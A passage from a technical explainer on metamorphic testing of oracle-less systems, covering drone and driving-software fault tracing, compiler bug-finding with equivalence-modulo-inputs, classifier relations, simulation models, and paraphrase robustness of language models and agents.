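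To confirm this, the tester replays the recorded inputs through the planner with the wall in its correct position. If the planner now leaves 3 metres of clearance, the perception error is enough to explain the near miss. If it still plans to pass at half a metre, the planner also has a fault. Modules that store earlier data, such as object trackers, need the whole recording up to that moment, because a single frame may not reproduce their behaviour.

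In a replay, the system's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so the tester should also fly the scenario again in the simulator, replacing perception's output with the true positions throughout the flight.

Sometimes no single module is the cause, as in many of the Pylot collisions described earlier. The tester may then have to replace the outputs of two modules at once to see whether small errors in both combine to cause the deviation.

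### Comparing two versions of the software

If an earlier version of the drone's software flies normally at 150° in the same simulator, something in the update has probably made the difference. CoCoMagic searches for cases like this in driving systems. It uses the same kind of co-evolutionary search as its predecessor, CoCoMEGA, but with a different goal. Let E be the extent to which a version violates a relation, with a negative value if it satisfies the relation. The tool looks for scenarios with a large value of:

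|max(E of the new version, 0) − max(E of the old version, 0)|

The result is zero if both versions satisfy the relation or violate it equally, so the search does not target faults that the update left unchanged.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the original version of the driving system InterFuser with one they had retrained on additional data. In one scenario, they added a pedestrian at a junction and changed the weather to rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version drove close past the pedestrian. With 500 simulations per search, the average difference between versions was 40% larger in the scenarios CoCoMagic found than in those from random search.

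The tool then summarises its findings with RuleFit, an algorithm that builds many decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and keeps a small set that predicts the differences well. One rule linked worse behaviour in the new version to a slow-moving car with a pedestrian extremely close on its left. Another linked better behaviour to driving slowly in very dark conditions.

RuleFit produced about 29 rules per search, with about two conditions each. A random forest, a more complex prediction method, made slightly smaller errors but used about 1,010 branches, too many for a person to read. Four industry experts rated ten of the rules. They judged the rules easy or very easy to understand in 31 of 40 ratings, and considerably or very useful for choosing what to test next in 30 of 40.

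The rules are weaker as predictions, with an average error of 0.71, about half the average difference of 1.35 between the two versions in the scenarios found. The researchers describe the rules as starting points for investigation, not definitive diagnoses.

A difference between versions also doesn't prove that the new one is worse. One of the relations in the study requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when its own position changes. A car that starts in a different lane may need to steer differently, so a version that violates this relation could drive better. The tester still has to check whether the relation applies.

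### From prediction to mechanism

A rule can predict a deviation without identifying its cause. Suppose a car's violations are most common when a pedestrian is close on the left. If the pedestrians in those scenarios are also usually in shadow, the darkness may be causing the violations. The tester can check by moving the shadow and leaving the pedestrian in place. If the car fails to slow down in 18 of 20 runs with the shadow and in 1 of 20 without it, the shadow contributes to the failures.

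This intervention identifies a cause in the scene but does not explain what happens inside the software. Low light might, for example, reduce the detector's confidence until it discards the pedestrian, so the planner has nothing to brake for. The tester can check this explanation. If it is right, the pedestrian should be missing from the detector's output in the bad runs, and inserting the pedestrian into the planner's input should make the car brake.

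A repair provides further evidence if it follows from the proposed mechanism. The deviation should disappear over enough runs to rule out chance and return when the tester undoes the repair. Undoing the repair matters because almost any change to a complex system can alter its timing, and a timing change alone partly fixed the early landings in Adigun and colleagues' drone tests.

Repairs to neural networks are harder to interpret. If a developer retrains the detector with more pictures of pedestrians in shadow and the car then brakes, the detector may have learned to recognize pedestrians in shadow. But retraining can change millions of parameters, and any additional data might have improved the detector. Retraining a second copy with the same number of ordinary pictures would provide a fair comparison.

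After any repair, the tester should run the whole family again. A change that restores 3 metres of clearance at 150° could reduce it at 240°. It could also bring the drone closer to the wall at every heading, and then no outlier would reveal the problem.

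## Comparison with other systems that lack a test oracle

Vehicles and robots are difficult to test with metamorphic relations because many scenarios are only roughly equivalent, runs vary by chance, the majority outcome can be wrong, and a fault may be in any module. Other systems without a test oracle have only some of these problems.

| System | How exact is the equivalence? | Are outputs repeatable? | What do testers compare? | How do they trace a violation? |
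|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Exact | Yes, if the test program is deterministic | A variant with the original, or several compilers | Shrink the program until the faulty step is visible |
| Search engine | Exact in logic, approximate in practice | Not always | Usually two queries | Vary the query, since the code is secret |
| Classifier | Exact for some algorithms | Yes, if training has no uncontrolled randomness | Usually two trained classifiers | Look for a coding error, then ask whether the algorithm suits the data |
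| Industrial simulation model | Depends on the specification | Usually | Two runs | Vary the inputs, since the code is often hidden |
| Language model | Approximate | Often not | Usually two answers | Read the answers, since the cause may lie in the model's parameters |
| Vehicle or robot | Exact for rotations and shifts of the whole scene, otherwise approximate | Often not | Two runs or a family | Check the test first, then the modules |

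### Deleting code that never runs

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. It also optimises the program, for example by removing steps that seem unnecessary. A faulty optimisation can silently change what the program does, and a tester can rarely say what a program of several thousand lines should output.

In 2014, Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, proposed a way round this. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if:

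P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

They may behave differently on any other input. This makes equivalent programs easy to produce. The researchers' tool, Orion, works in three steps:

1. It compiles a program without optimisation, runs it on the chosen inputs, and records the output and which lines ran.
2. It randomly deletes some of the lines that did not run. It makes about eight variants of each program in this way.
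3. It compiles every variant at several levels of optimisation, runs it on the same inputs, and compares the output with the recorded one.

The deleted lines never ran, so the output has to stay the same. But the compiler must produce code that works for all inputs, including those that would have reached the deleted lines, so the deletion can change which optimisations it applies.

For example, one program worked with every compiler the researchers tried. After Orion deleted a few unexecuted statements, one function became short enough for the compiler Clang to copy it into the code that called it. One optimisation then read slightly past the end of a small data structure, and another treated this read as illegal and left out instructions that should have filled the structure with values.

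In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM. The compilers' developers confirmed 147 separate bugs and had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. Ninety-five of the confirmed bugs made the compiler produce wrong code, and the rest caused crashes or very slow compilation. None of the original programs had triggered a bug.

Later tools made more elaborate changes. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (2015) reports finding 72 new bugs in 19 months. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016), whose tool also alters code that runs, reports finding 168 in 13 months. *QEMI* (2026) applies the idea to quantum software.

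Even here, programs assumed to be equivalent can behave differently. The tool that recorded which lines ran sometimes marked a loop as unexecuted even though statements inside it had run. Deleting the loop would have changed the output and produced a false alarm, as the unrotated sun did in the drone tests. Orion therefore deletes a statement only if nothing inside it ran.

To trace a violation, Le and colleagues shrank the program with two reduction tools in turn until neither could remove anything more. This was still slow, and although they found many inconsistencies in variants of real open-source projects, they could reduce only one enough to report it. Of their 195 reports, 35 turned out to duplicate known bugs, even though the researchers had made sure that every report described different symptoms. Outlying drone flights may likewise share causes, so a tester may have far fewer faults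 than outliers.

### Voting among compilers

An older method is to compile one program with several compilers and suspect any whose result differs from the rest. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* notes that few programs trigger bugs in more than one compiler, so the majority is usually right. Correlated failures like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment are still possible but seem less of a problem with compilers.

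Orion needs only one compiler, while Csmith generates random programs for comparing compilers. Orion found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC in less than a year, roughly as many as Csmith had found over several years. Csmith generated most of the programs that Orion altered, so the two methods can be combined.

Voting would be less informative for driving systems than for compilers. Correct compilers must produce programs with the same output when given the same valid, deterministic source program, but two good driving systems may pass a parked van at different distances, or one may wait while the other goes.

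The closest parallel to a family of equivalent scenarios comes from testing software libraries. *Dreaming up Metamorphic Relations*, by Lascu, Windsor and colleagues, describes a tool called MF++ that runs many equivalent sequences of operations on the same data and expects all the results to agree. For instance, rotating a row of bits all the way round leaves it unchanged, and so does rotating it left and then right by the same distance. If the results differ, either the library has a fault or the sequences were not equivalent, in which case the tester corrects them and starts again.

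One of their relations replaces the remainder of a division, a mod b, with a − b × (a/b), where a/b is rounded to a whole number. This exposed a bug in Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true. Z3 had wrongly concluded that a formula could be true. Such a test needs no tolerance, and any disagreement is worth investigating, whether or not there is a majority.

### Narrower searches

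Adding a word to a search should narrow it. If R(q) is the set of results for a query q, and k is an extra word, then:

R(q + k) ⊆ R(q)

Search engines seldom let anyone list all their results, so testers compare the reported totals instead. Segura and colleagues give an example in which Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". These totals satisfy the relation. But as with Apollo's obstacles, comparing totals is a weaker check than testing inclusion, because some of the 8,380 pages could be missing from the longer list.

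Google qualified its larger total with "about". If a narrower query returned a slightly larger total than a broader one, a rough estimate might explain the difference without any page being missing. The collection of pages may also change between the two searches, which a tester can check by repeating the first query after the second.

Someone outside the company cannot inspect the code, but can still learn something by varying the query. If the violation occurs only with one particular extra word, that word is a good place for the developers to start.

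### Classifiers that suit their data badly

A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, by Xie, Ho and colleagues (2011), is the standard study of metamorphic relations for such programs. It distinguishes properties that an algorithm must have from those its users merely expect.

The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm finds the k training examples most similar to a new item and predicts the most common class among them. Suppose each example consists of a height and a weight, and the algorithm measures similarity by straight-line distance. Swapping the two columns throughout the data does not change any distance, so the predictions should stay the same. Swapping the names of two classes should swap those names in the predictions, which is a form of equivariance.

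A program that violates either relation probably has a coding error, but a tie can also cause a violation. If two neighbours are cats and two are dogs, the program may choose whichever name comes first in its list, and it will choose the same name again after the tester swaps the labels.

Other violations occur in flawless code. Suppose a new item has a height of 1.70 metres and a weight of 70 kilograms, and there are two training examples:

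| Training example | Height | Weight | Distance with height in metres | Distance with height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 m | 70 kg | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 1.70 m | 72 kg | 2 | 2 |

The nearest neighbour is A if the heights are in metres and B if they are in centimetres. A user would reasonably expect the unit to make no difference. The program calculates the distances correctly, but the algorithm is poorly suited to data in arbitrary units unless the user rescales the data first.

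Many violations in driving tests are like this. When DeepTest changed a network's steering by altering an image, the network was usually computing exactly what its parameters specified. Fixing the violation in those cases requires different training data or a different design, because no line of code is faulty.

The exact relations also hold only approximately for neural networks. Training usually begins from random parameters, so swapping two input columns pairs each with different starting values, even with the same random seed. The trained networks may then give different outputs for a few items although the code is correct.

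### Simulated machines

Engineering companies often exchange simulation models in a standard package called a functional mock-up unit. The recipient can run the model but may not be able to see its code. *Validation of Dynamic Simulation Models using Metamorphic Testing and Given-When-Then Patterns* (Sudheerbabu, Truscan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests such models with relations based on requirements and expert knowledge.

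*Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process. Several language-model agents read a simulation model's specification, wrote relations in the same Given-When-Then format as AutoMT, and generated tests. The simulation model represented a system that cools a ship engine's lubricating oil. Under one relation, if the engine's load increased and the other inputs stayed the same, the oil and cooling water leaving the system had to become warmer eventually.

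The researchers ran the process ten times, producing about 56 tests per run. On average, 25.9% of the tests failed. The model's designers had already tested it by hand, so the researchers assumed it was correct and counted every failure as a false alarm. A domain expert had judged the relations meaningful, which suggests that expert approval doesn't guarantee reliable tests.

In several failures, an output first moved in the expected direction but settled before satisfying the relation. In others, it settled outside the tolerance. The researchers suspect that the tests changed the inputs by unsuitable amounts. The model's controller may also be a reason, because it opens a valve to bring the oil back to a set temperature and so may cancel the increase that a relation requires.

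The failure rate ranged from 8% to 47% across sessions, although the simulation model and the settings stayed the same. The difference must have come mainly from the tests the agents happened to write. A tester who ran only one session could have formed a very different impression of the model.

### Rewording a question

Language models present most of the difficulties described so far. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with these models. They point out that many questions have several acceptable answers, and that a model may answer the same question differently even with settings meant to prevent this.

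The largest experiment is by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one statement follows from another. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% violated their relation.

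| Change to the text | Tests that violated the relation |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | 11% |
| Sentences shuffled | 14% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |

In the first row, two runs on identical text disagreed in 10% of tests, so much of the apparent effect of an irrelevant sentence may be random variation. The comparison is rough because not every change applied to all four tasks.

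Cho and colleagues concluded that random variation was not a major concern. They reran each of the 99,099 tests that had produced violations another nine times, and 62% failed in most of the ten runs. The other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single violation in those tests is weak evidence about the effect of changing the text.

The researchers then read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms. The false alarm rate depended heavily on the relation and the task, and *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software they used, reports a range from 0% to 70%. They read equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share of false alarms among all violations could be higher or lower than 38%.

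The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. In one test, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing the answers badly. A model could correctly answer "son" or "successor" when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the comparison treated these answers as different.

The relations also missed many wrong answers. The researchers had the correct answers to the original questions, and in about 27% of all tests the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation was violated. The relations therefore flagged only about 10 in every 37 wrong answers. They miss an error that persists when the question is reworded, just as comparing a drone's flights at different headings misses a fault if the drone passes too close to a wall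 at every heading.

These models are now old, so the violation rates are weak evidence about current ones. But language is still ambiguous, so testers of newer models will have to decide whether "son" and "successor" agree.

Tracing a failure to its cause is harder in a language model than in a compiler. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, where a failing test leads to a place in the code, with a language model, where the cause may be spread across billions of parameters. A developer can add instructions or filter the output without finding the cause.

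### Agents that act

Researchers have applied similar changes to agents, which use a language model to work through a task in several steps. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, and one with the facts reordered. They scored each solution by its similarity in meaning to a reference solution and called a result stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Between 27.0% and 79.6% of results were stable, depending on the model.

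Adding a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception lowered every model's average score by 0.09 to 0.45. The researchers acknowledge that this change does not strictly preserve the meaning. They also ran each version only once, with settings that allow answers to vary, so it is hard to tell how much of the instability came from the wording. The score also has a weakness, because a solution with one wrong number can be very similar to the correct one.

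For agents that use tools, the final state of the world is often easier to judge than their text. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents carry out tasks such as booking a flight, then checked whether the reservation was confirmed for the right passenger. Agents could take different steps as long as the result was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 attempts (96.9%) with the original instructions and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) after rewording, reordering and irrelevant additions. The attempts covered only 20 different tasks.

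Checking only the end state has the same drawback as the task check for vision-language-action robots, since an agent may reach the right result by a wasteful or risky route. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure several things separately. If p is the share of successful runs of a task, their measure of consistent outcomes is:

(2p − 1)²

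One measure of consistency across repeated runs is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Another compares the order of actions in repeated runs by edit distance. A third measure, for rewording, divides the success rate on paraphrased instructions by the original rate. This ratio can hide violations. If rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the ratio is 1 although twenty outcomes have changed.

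Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability across 15 models had brought only small improvements in reliability. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of an agent by running many trials of each and checking whether the new version violates a relation more often by a set margin. This is similar to the statistical metamorphic testing described earlier for crash rates.

### Choosing an answer by majority

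Language-model developers also use majorities to improve answers. In self-consistency, a program sends a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and attributes it to errors that differ from one attempt to the next. When the wrong answers differ, the correct answer can be the most common one even if most attempts are wrong.

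Voting over more attempts lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect on hard science problems. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 10%. The most common answer among 64 attempts is then right only about 20% of the time.

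Wrong answers often match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem were identical was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. But it also made the models wrong less often, so voting did not become noticeably less useful overall.

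Different models can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

A voting program discards minority answers because it must return one answer immediately. In outlier investigation, a tester has time to examine why a run differed and may find that it was the only correct one. Self-consistency voting also repeats the same question, so it reveals only random variation, whereas equivalent scenarios vary the heading or wording and can also reveal faults that depend on those changes.

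Overruling a majority can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "regressions" separately from "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one. Separate counts would also be useful for repairs to a drone, because a tester who records only the total would see a repair that fixes three headings and spoils two as an improvement of one.

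### When actions change what comes next

Much of this experience also applies to vehicles and robots. Compiler testing shows the value of exact equivalence, which is a reason to rotate a whole scene rather than add snow to it. The language-model results show why testers should run unchanged scenarios as a baseline and have people judge a sample of the violations. These practices work whether or not the system acts on its surroundings.

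The compiler method itself transfers best to recorded data, where a tester can demand nearly identical results from a perception module.

In a closed loop, even deleting something unused is less certain to leave the result unchanged. A deterministic program that skips some code on a given input skips it every time, so deleting that code makes no difference. But suppose a parked van stays out of range of a car's sensors throughout a simulated drive, and the drive is then repeated without the van. A small delay could lead the car to take another street in the second run, where it would have met the van. Another driver might also have steered round the van in the first run and affected the car indirectly.

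Voting is also harder to apply to driving than to answers to a single mathematics problem, because fifty drives that begin identically can soon lead to different situations. After 20 seconds, some cars may be waiting for a pedestrian whom others have already passed. The most common steering angle at that moment means very little, so the tester has to compare whole drives or moments when the situations still match.

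Among systems that lack a test oracle, language-model agents are the most similar to autonomous vehicles. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how an early variation can spread through an agent's later steps and change the outcome. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that an agent's memory makes its behaviour depend on its history, and that nobody can list all its acceptable courses of action. Testers also have to restore the agent's memory and surroundings before every run.

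Feedback can also hide a fault. If a car's perception places the lane 20 centimetres too far left, the car may correct its course as it gets closer, so the two paths match and the relation holds.
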